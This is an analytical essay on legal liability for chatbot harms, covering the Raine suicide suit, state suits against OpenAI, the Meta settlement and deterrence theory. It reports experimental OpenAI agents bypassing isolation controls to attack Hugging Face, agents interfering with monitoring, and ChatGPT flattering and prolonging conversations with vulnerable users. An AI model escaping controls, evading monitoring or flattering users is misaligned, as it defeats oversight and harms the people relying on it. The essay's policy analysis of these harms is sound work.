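Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its design choices put engagement over safety and that ChatGPT drew Adam away from the people who could have supported him (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. If those figures are right, OpenAI could detect the danger but had not set up its monitoring system to end the conversation.

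In October 2025 the family amended its complaint to allege intentional misconduct. The family now claims that OpenAI loosened the model's instructions for conversations about self-harm to keep people talking.

The family also alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to market. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a separate case, alleges that in spring 2024 OpenAI moved the launch forward to the day before a competing release by Google and replaced months of safety testing with a single week. It also alleges that Sam Altman overruled staff who asked for more time, and that the team that tests for catastrophic risks later admitted the process had been "squeezed". When *The Washington Post* reported on the launch in July 2024, OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

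Even if the testing was too short, the family has to connect it to Adam's death. The team looked for catastrophic risks, and more weeks of that work might have revealed nothing about the dangers to a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night. As late as April 2025, OpenAI's launch tests did not track sycophancy. The family would have a stronger case if it could show that a longer review would have covered long emotional conversations, or that a manager rejected a proposal to test them.

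OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product, because its terms forbid users from seeking advice on self-harm.

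The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and objected that it blamed Adam, PC Gamer reported. OpenAI said the family had quoted Adam's chats selectively, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. According to Asianet Newsable, the family's side also complained that OpenAI had not addressed the claim that it rushed GPT-4o.

OpenAI has a serious argument about causation, because a long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that the chatbot made the difference, though Kaley's jury found Meta liable despite her difficult childhood. The referrals to help are also evidence of care, but they don't contradict the family's figures, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the same conversation. The misuse defence looks weaker. In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the maker could not have foreseen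 it, and a company that forbids such conversations and monitors for them has evidently foreseen them.

By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many similar cases are now moving through a coordinated proceeding in California's courts. It also reports that one advocacy group and its co-counsel filed four suits in October, on top of a dozen earlier suits.

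In some newer cases, the alleged victim is someone other than the user. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions and helped her plan her husband's murder, and that OpenAI prioritises engagement over safety. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Conway's ruling on foreseeable risk may help the plaintiff in that case, but a crime against strangers is harder to foresee than harm to the user.

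### The states' suits over ChatGPT

State attorneys general have mostly built their cases on what OpenAI told the public. On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in its own courts, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages in their complaints. Florida had sued in June. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

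| Suit | Allegations about engagement | Allegations about safety claims | Legal theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states | Flattery and imitated emotion manipulate users and build dependence | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, and as reliable | Mainly deception of consumers; also privacy law in Montana, for example, and a separate count over agent testing in Iowa |
| Florida | The same, and ChatGPT prolongs conversations to gain training data and sell subscriptions | OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and falsely claimed adequate safety testing | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance |
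| Texas | ChatGPT is addictive to children | ChatGPT often gives harmful advice despite OpenAI's safety claims | Consumer protection |

The eight states say that OpenAI kept up a façade of safety, which included its former non-profit structure and a broken promise of computing power for safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

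Florida accuses OpenAI of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The state quotes an advertisement that says "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To prove deception, it has to show that such statements were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, but it doesn't have to show why OpenAI designed the chatbot as it did. Each wilful violation can cost OpenAI up to $10,000, and Florida treats a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

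Florida supports its claims about engagement with the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly convinced that he had made a great mathematical discovery. It told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the chats found that ChatGPT had flattered him in 91% of its messages.

Florida treats this flattery as a feature that OpenAI designed to keep people using the product, whereas OpenAI has called the release of its sycophantic GPT-4o update a mistake. Florida also links OpenAI's admission about that update to Adam Raine's death, but he died on 11 April 2025, and OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April. The admission doesn't prove that the earlier version was sycophantic too, although it may have been.

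Florida's scientific evidence has a similar weakness. The state cites the MIT and OpenAI trial's finding that people who chatted more were lonelier, but doesn't mention that the participants chose how long to chat.

Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. It alleges that in December 2022 he assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, and that when the board asked for proof, it learned that the panel had not approved some of them. In 2023 he allegedly told OpenAI's president that a model needed no safety review, citing legal advice that the company's general counsel did not recognise. If Florida can prove this, the case will show that a review panel gives a board little protection when the board hears of the panel's decisions only through the chief executive.

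Florida bases most of its complaint on news reports, published research and public statements. The state alleges at length that OpenAI's leaders put profit first, but it makes no allegations about the goals, performance reviews or promotions of the people who built ChatGPT.

### California's case about the speed of research

California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns an attack on Hugging Face that July by experimental OpenAI agents, which lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack.

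The alleged pressure here is to develop the next model quickly, and the neglected safety work is containing and monitoring experiments. A guardrail metric for very long sessions would not have helped. The multitask problem could still apply if a laboratory rewards researchers for fast results and notices security work only when it fails.

California's legal theories also differ from those in *Garcia*, because Hugging Face was not injured as the user of a defective chatbot. The state relies on public nuisance and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

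California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own safety policies. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure conditions. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The policies can show what OpenAI thought necessary, and breaking them could make its public assurances misleading. Developers might respond by promising less, but the largest must still publish a safety framework under a California law in force since January 2026.

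In August, OpenAI acknowledged the central event in California's lawsuit, in which experimental models bypassed controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California says the company also told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The number of incidents doesn't show how serious they were, and the state complains that OpenAI has refused to provide the details and has answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

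OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company paused some of its training after the attack. The known damage was limited, since Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

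These are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI is indifferent to safety, but they mostly concern what it did after the attack. California also uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, much as plaintiffs used Meta's research. The state cites the company's October report that internal agents had been able to interfere with monitoring.

California wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total at most $400,000. Counting each misled customer as a violation could make the total much larger. No court had reported a decision on these requests less than three weeks after the filing.

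### What discovery would have to show

Plaintiffs can win many of these claims without proving that anyone's bonus caused the harm, because a jury can find a design defective without knowing why the company chose it. Motive matters more for punitive damages and court orders. A judge who thinks that promotion rules produced a dangerous feature has a reason to order new rules. Without evidence about the rules, the judge will probably just order the company to fix the feature.

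In Ruth's case, the family would start with the company's 5% growth target and her team's 2% goal. They would then need the launch record to show that the director heard about the three-hour sessions, and her review and promotion document to show that managers rewarded her for the growth. One promotion proves little, because she may have earned it for other work. Ratings for several hundred engineers could show whether those who raised engagement were rated higher than those who reduced harm. The company would object that personnel files are private, but it could remove the names without hiding the pattern.

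The family would also have to show that the feature caused the nineteen-year-old's very long sessions, and Ruth's A/B test would be limited evidence of that. The share of users with very long sessions rose from 0.40% to 0.46%, so about 40 of every 46 users who had them with the new version would have had them anyway. On these figures alone, there is only a 13% chance that the feature caused his. The chance would exceed 50% only if the feature more than doubled the rate.

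The average may hide a stronger effect on lonely users. If the company's data showed that the share among users like him had risen from 2% to 5%, the chance would be 60%. His chat logs could be even better evidence if they showed that he repeatedly tried to say goodnight and a personal question drew him back.

The memo in which the head of ChatGPT asked for 5% more daily users can't show what OpenAI's engineers were working towards when Adam Raine used the product, because it dates from October 2025, six months after he died. In *Raine*, his parents would need the team's goals from 2024 and early 2025, the performance reviews of the people who worked on GPT-4o, and any request for more testing that a manager turned down.

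California would need the deadlines for the July experiments, the names of the people who approved any departures from the safety policies, and the performance reviews of researchers who had stopped or delayed a test. If managers rated those researchers as highly as their colleagues, the state's claim about OpenAI's culture would be much weaker.

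## The case for outside liability, audits and whistleblower protection

If a judge orders Ruth's company to switch off the personal questions after an hour, the order fixes only that feature. Ruth's next idea will still go to a product director with a growth target. Advocates of outside pressure think the director will take harm to users seriously only when it costs the company money, however good his safety reviewer is.

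The multitask model supports outside liability, audits and whistleblower protection, because an employer doesn't take injuries to users into account when setting bonus rates until someone makes the company pay. The timing of several reforms also supports these measures. Meta made "Take a Break" a default for teenagers after dozens of states had sued it, and Boeing changed its bonuses after a panel blew out of an aircraft in flight.

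### What it takes to deter a company

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that offenders weigh the expected penalty against the gain. For a company, a harmful design stops paying when

*p* × *D* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that a court holds the company liable, *D* is the amount it then pays, and *G* is the extra profit from the harmful design compared with a safer one.

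Suppose Ruth's feature causes $6 million in injuries a year and earns $2 million more than the version that stops asking personal questions after an hour. Many injured users never sue, and others sue and lose. The table uses a 10% interest rate, so a dollar due in eight years costs the company about 47 cents today.

| Chance of paying | When it pays | Damages | Expected cost today | Does the feature still pay? |
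|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | At once | $6 million | $6 million | No |
| 25% | At once | $6 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| 25% | After eight years | $6 million | $0.7 million | Yes |
| 25% | After eight years | $24 million | $2.8 million | No |

The last row uses a rule from *Punitive Damages* (1998) by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. If a company escapes liability in three cases out of four, a court should make it pay four times the harm in the fourth. Unlike the law in most American states, the rule doesn't depend on malice.

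Even $24 million may not influence the director, who could have another job by the time the company pays. The company could solve this by charging the expected $2.8 million to his budget in the year of the launch. He would then have a reason to stop rewarding engineers for long sessions, which makes this the most direct way for liability to affect Ruth's performance review. No large chatbot developer is known to do it.

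### Krawiec on cosmetic compliance

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, criticised treating companies more leniently because they have compliance programmes. A judge can see a code of conduct and a training schedule, but can't easily see whether they change what employees do. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore pay for the visible parts, collect the legal benefit and continue the misconduct. Krawiec's review of existing studies found little evidence that ethics codes and similar measures reduced misconduct. She feared that the law was deterring too little misconduct while encouraging companies to spend heavily on programmes that may not work.

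She also explained that such rules spread because legislators leave words like "effective" vague and let companies, lawyers and compliance consultants define them. Companies prefer programmes that don't disrupt the business, and consultants prefer ones they can sell.

Ruth's reviewer fits this account closely. The company can tell a jury that a safety specialist attended the launch meeting, although its rules let the director ignore her. But Krawiec's worry about leniency applies better to prosecutors' decisions than to sentencing, where judges have hardly ever given the credit for a compliance programme. The bank studies also suggest that some internal arrangements are more than cosmetic, at least when the risk officer is senior and well paid. Krawiec's argument is stronger against giving a company credit for having a safety team than against giving it credit for launches that the team changed.

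### Weil's case for stricter liability

Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, is mainly concerned with AI disasters that could kill very large numbers of people. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that negligence law is too weak to deal with them, because a plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and for some dangers nobody yet knows of one. He wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful.

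A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts to sue in. Weil proposes charging for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal it. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a one in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, with $50 million of damage. If the smaller accident happens, the court would add $10 billion in punitive damages to the $50 million, because a 1% chance of paying $10 billion also has an expected cost of $100 million. Weil would not require proof of malice, and he supports compulsory insurance so that developers can pay the damages.

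The court can do this calculation only if it can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the right addition is $1 billion. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. Legislation might be needed to get around this limit.

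Weil's proposal would do less for the nineteen-year-old in hospital, whose injury courts can already compensate. His family would benefit from strict liability, but would still have to prove that the chatbot caused his injury.

### Weak proof, empty pockets and hidden research

Proving causation is a serious problem for deterrence. Based on the A/B test alone, there is a 13% chance that Ruth's feature caused a given user's very long sessions. Suppose 460,000 people have such sessions, one in 5,000 of them suffers an injury worth $500,000, and the feature is responsible for 12 of the 92 injuries. If each injured user must show that the feature was more likely than not to blame, and none has better evidence, the company pays nothing for the $6 million of harm it caused. It pays $46 million if jurors lose patience and compensate all 92.

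A court could instead make the company pay 13% of every claim, which comes to the correct $6 million. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court did something similar for women who could not tell which manufacturer had made the harmful drug their mothers had taken. Courts have rarely extended the idea to other products. State attorneys general can avoid much of the difficulty by suing for deception.

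A start-up with $50 million has little reason to care whether its product might do $100 million or $1 billion of damage, since it can lose only what it has. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged dangerous companies more. Liability can also discourage companies from doing research that might become evidence against them, so it works better when companies must also measure harm or an outsider has access to the data.

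Companies can fairly object that they must compensate the people a chatbot hurts but receive no payment from those it comforts for free. If damages far exceed the harm, a developer may withdraw a product that does more good than harm, or stop it from discussing loneliness at all.

### What Meta agreed to pay

Meta's settlement with the states is a large test of whether the threat of financial penalties changes a product. Four states had been at trial in Oakland for eight days when the parties announced the settlement on 26 August 2026. The states had been seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties as well as design changes, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, which Chief District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved as a consent judgment, meaning the court can enforce it as its own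 order.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 47 participating states, the District of Columbia and three territories, more than the 29 states that Law360 counted. Texas made a separate agreement, which could bring the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

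According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), only about $12.7 billion of that money is guaranteed, and the company will pay it in yearly instalments over ten years. It will pay the other $5.3 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and also pay matching sums to the states.

Spread evenly, the guaranteed sum is $1.27 billion a year. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the yearly payment is roughly 0.6% of revenue, or about two days' worth. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), the Center for Digital Democracy estimates that if Meta pays about $17 billion in all, the yearly cost is around ten days' profit. The group concludes that the penalty doesn't change the company's calculation.

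These comparisons make the payment look small, but most of Meta's revenue has nothing to do with American teenagers, and the deterrence formula compares the payment only with the profit from the harmful design. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion in 2022 from advertising to US users under 18. The guaranteed annual payment is about a quarter of that. If compulsive features brought in a fifth of the $4.8 billion, they earned Meta just under $1 billion a year, less than it will now pay each year for a decade. If they brought in half, they earned more than the payment. Meta has not published how much these features brought in.

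Delayed payment also makes the settlement cheaper. Meta expects to record a legal expense of about $10 billion, presumably reduced because money due in the 2030s is worth less today.

The payment is also a poor guide to Meta's future incentives. Meta owes the $12.7 billion whether its next feature is safe or harmful, so the sum deters only by showing what another lawsuit might cost. That threat is real because thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

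### What Meta agreed to change

The court-ordered changes bind Meta more directly. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes and offer a feed that its algorithms have not personalised. Direct messages don't count towards the limit and still work at night.

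The two-hour daily limit is well above the 46 minutes a day that Instagram had expected its average user to spend in 2026, so it will mainly affect the heaviest teenage users. It is stricter than the New Mexico order, which allows 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. However, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that his state had won a ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, which the larger deal lacks.

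Meta's settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The child-advocacy group Fairplay was disappointed that personalised recommendations stay on by default, and doubted that reminders to take a break would work. The settlement's effect also depends heavily on whether Meta can tell who is under 18. The company has a year to meet specified standards of accuracy in distinguishing children, teenagers and adults, but it builds the classification system itself and earns more when the system misclassifies a fifteen-year-old as an adult.

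The conditional payment is an unusual attempt to deal with competition. If rivals accept comparable rules, Meta would owe another $5.3 billion, its daily limit would drop to one hour, and its night-time block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta has still publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, so either it expects them to refuse or it thinks the same restrictions on its rivals are worth the money. Calvert notes that TikTok and YouTube may prefer to pay and change their designs now rather than face the states in court later.

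James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal proves "the prospect of paying real money works". The timing seems to support him, since Meta had defended its designs for years and agreed to the deal in the second week of a trial over an enormous sum. Nobody yet knows whether teenagers will be better off, because the restrictions are only a few months old and many young users will look for ways round them.

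### The auditor and the performance review

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must both approve the auditor. The auditor can question Meta's staff, examine its systems, and read the raw data and internal messages needed for the work. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the states. Swift (2026) reports in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that New Mexico could not get such an auditor in its own court order.

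This is far more access than Ruth's reviewer had, but the judgment keeps privileged material from the auditor. That matters because Meta's lawyers advised researchers to cut passages about teenagers' vulnerability. The judgment protects staff who speak to the auditor, so a researcher could describe the missing findings even if the lawyers' emails stay confidential. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

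The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen, of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is therefore unlikely to see the data. Parents will have to trust the attorneys general, who have already called the deal a success. According to Gioino, the audits also last five years, while most of the restrictions last ten.

None of the changes that Meta or the California Attorney General announced deals with performance reviews, promotion or internal growth goals. Meta can apparently still reward an engineer for raising teenagers' use from 40 minutes a day to 100. The states had a precedent for asking for more, because the US Justice Department has required companies to add compliance to their bonus criteria in order to settle.

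The settlement could still affect engineers' performance reviews indirectly. Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, and a manager can easily make that target, or the accuracy of the age checks, a team's key result. Meta has a record of improving numbers it chooses to track, as it did with hate speech, but a team can meet a six-hour target by rejecting reports quickly. Faster rejections would not help the users Arturo Béjar wrote about in 2021, whose reports rarely led to content being removed. No public evidence yet shows that Meta has changed any engineer's goals because of the settlement.

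### California's SB 53 and protection for whistleblowers

Lawsuits over harmful products usually begin after someone is hurt. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is meant to expose some dangers earlier. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish and follow a safety framework if they have over $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

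The maximum fine is small compared with the value of launching a leading model a month early, so it alone is unlikely to stop a determined company. A published framework may matter more as evidence, like the safety policies that California cites against OpenAI, though a company can write a vague one.

SB 53 also forbids developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors and officers about the reports every quarter.

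Whistleblower law can affect performance reviews because a bad rating can be a form of retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the rating, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have given the same rating anyway. The rule removes a penalty for speaking up without rewarding it, and no published case has yet shown that it changed anyone's rating.

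Neither Ruth nor her reviewer would get this protection for a warning about long sessions. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control. So a feature that isolates thousands of people one at a time doesn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and the personal questions were probably legal.

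The evidence that whistleblowers matter comes mostly from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either the main financial regulator or the auditors did. In healthcare, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% were fired, left under pressure or lost responsibilities.

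The gap between industries suggests that money encourages people to come forward, although government payments may also make healthcare fraud easier to recognise. Jaron Wilde found in 2017 that companies misreported their finances less for at least two years after facing whistleblower allegations. Harm from a chatbot is harder to document than a false invoice, but much of what juries learned about Meta began with employees such as Frances Haugen. Her disclosures also seem to have made the company more guarded about its research, so whistleblower protection probably works best where companies are required to keep collecting evidence of harm.

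### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which American courts still argue over. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it took care, and that damage can include medically recognised harm to mental health. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise from later updates under its control.

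The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or its causal role once the claimant shows that it is likely.

If the nineteen-year-old lived in France and had used a version released after the new rules took effect, his family could ask for the A/B test, his chat logs and any survey of heavy users. The presumption would not apply if they relied on the test alone, because a 13% chance is not "likely", but the logs might give them stronger evidence.

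The directive itself provides no punitive damages, so a company that pays in only one in four cases will still bear too little of the cost. A company might respond by having its lawyers check designs earlier, or by giving each product team a limit on expected claims. There cannot be evidence of either effect yet, because the rules do not apply to any products until next week.

### Insurers as private regulators

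An insurer could in theory make a company pay now for the risk of a later lawsuit. If it charged Ruth's company an extra $3 million a year for having no guardrail on very long sessions, the product director would see the cost of that risk before anyone got hurt. He might then make the guardrail one of Ruth's goals.

Some insurers have sought to avoid AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

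An insurance exclusion can strengthen deterrence at a rich company, which then pays for harm out of its own funds, but at a start-up it may only mean that victims get nothing. Past experience also gives little reason to expect insurers to supervise engineers. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith's *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), which draws on interviews with people who buy and sell liability insurance for directors and officers, found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered or improve their behavior. No published study shows an AI insurer changing how a developer rewards its staff.

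### Making individuals pay

If the prospect of the company losing money doesn't influence a manager, a court could hold the manager personally liable. Florida is already trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable over ChatGPT. The District of Columbia has long pursued Mark Zuckerberg over Cambridge Analytica, and an appeals court revived that effort in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*.

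Since 2016, British regulators have been able to fine or ban a senior bank manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility. Banks must also hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years and can cancel it after misconduct. When the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said it had improved individuals' behaviour. That is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator, and their opinions can't show whether customers suffered less harm.

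A similar rule at Ruth's company would make the product director personally answerable for the three-hour sessions. He would probably ask for the survey, and would want Ruth's review to mention any risk she had failed to raise. He might also reject every unfamiliar feature, because he would lose his savings if one went wrong and get only a bonus if it went well.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers and holding them to professional standards, with malpractice liability for those who fall short, somewhat as the law treats doctors. If an engineer refused an unsafe order, the licence could give her a reason that her manager would have to respect. It would also weaken the argument that the company can always find another engineer, since any replacement would risk losing a licence too.

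Prosecutors can already charge an engineer who takes part in deliberate fraud. In 2017 an American court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who had helped design software to cheat emissions tests, to 40 months in prison. But Liang knew the software was meant to deceive regulators, whereas Ruth thought her feature was considerate, and the one figure that suggested otherwise reached a director who outranked her.

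Malpractice claims would have little effect on Ruth as long as California makes employers cover such losses. If the legislature changed that, a single $500,000 injury claim would cost her nearly 20 times the $25,500 annual difference between the top two grades on Meta's bonus scale. She would have good reason to work on something else, and the company might replace her with someone less worried about being sued.
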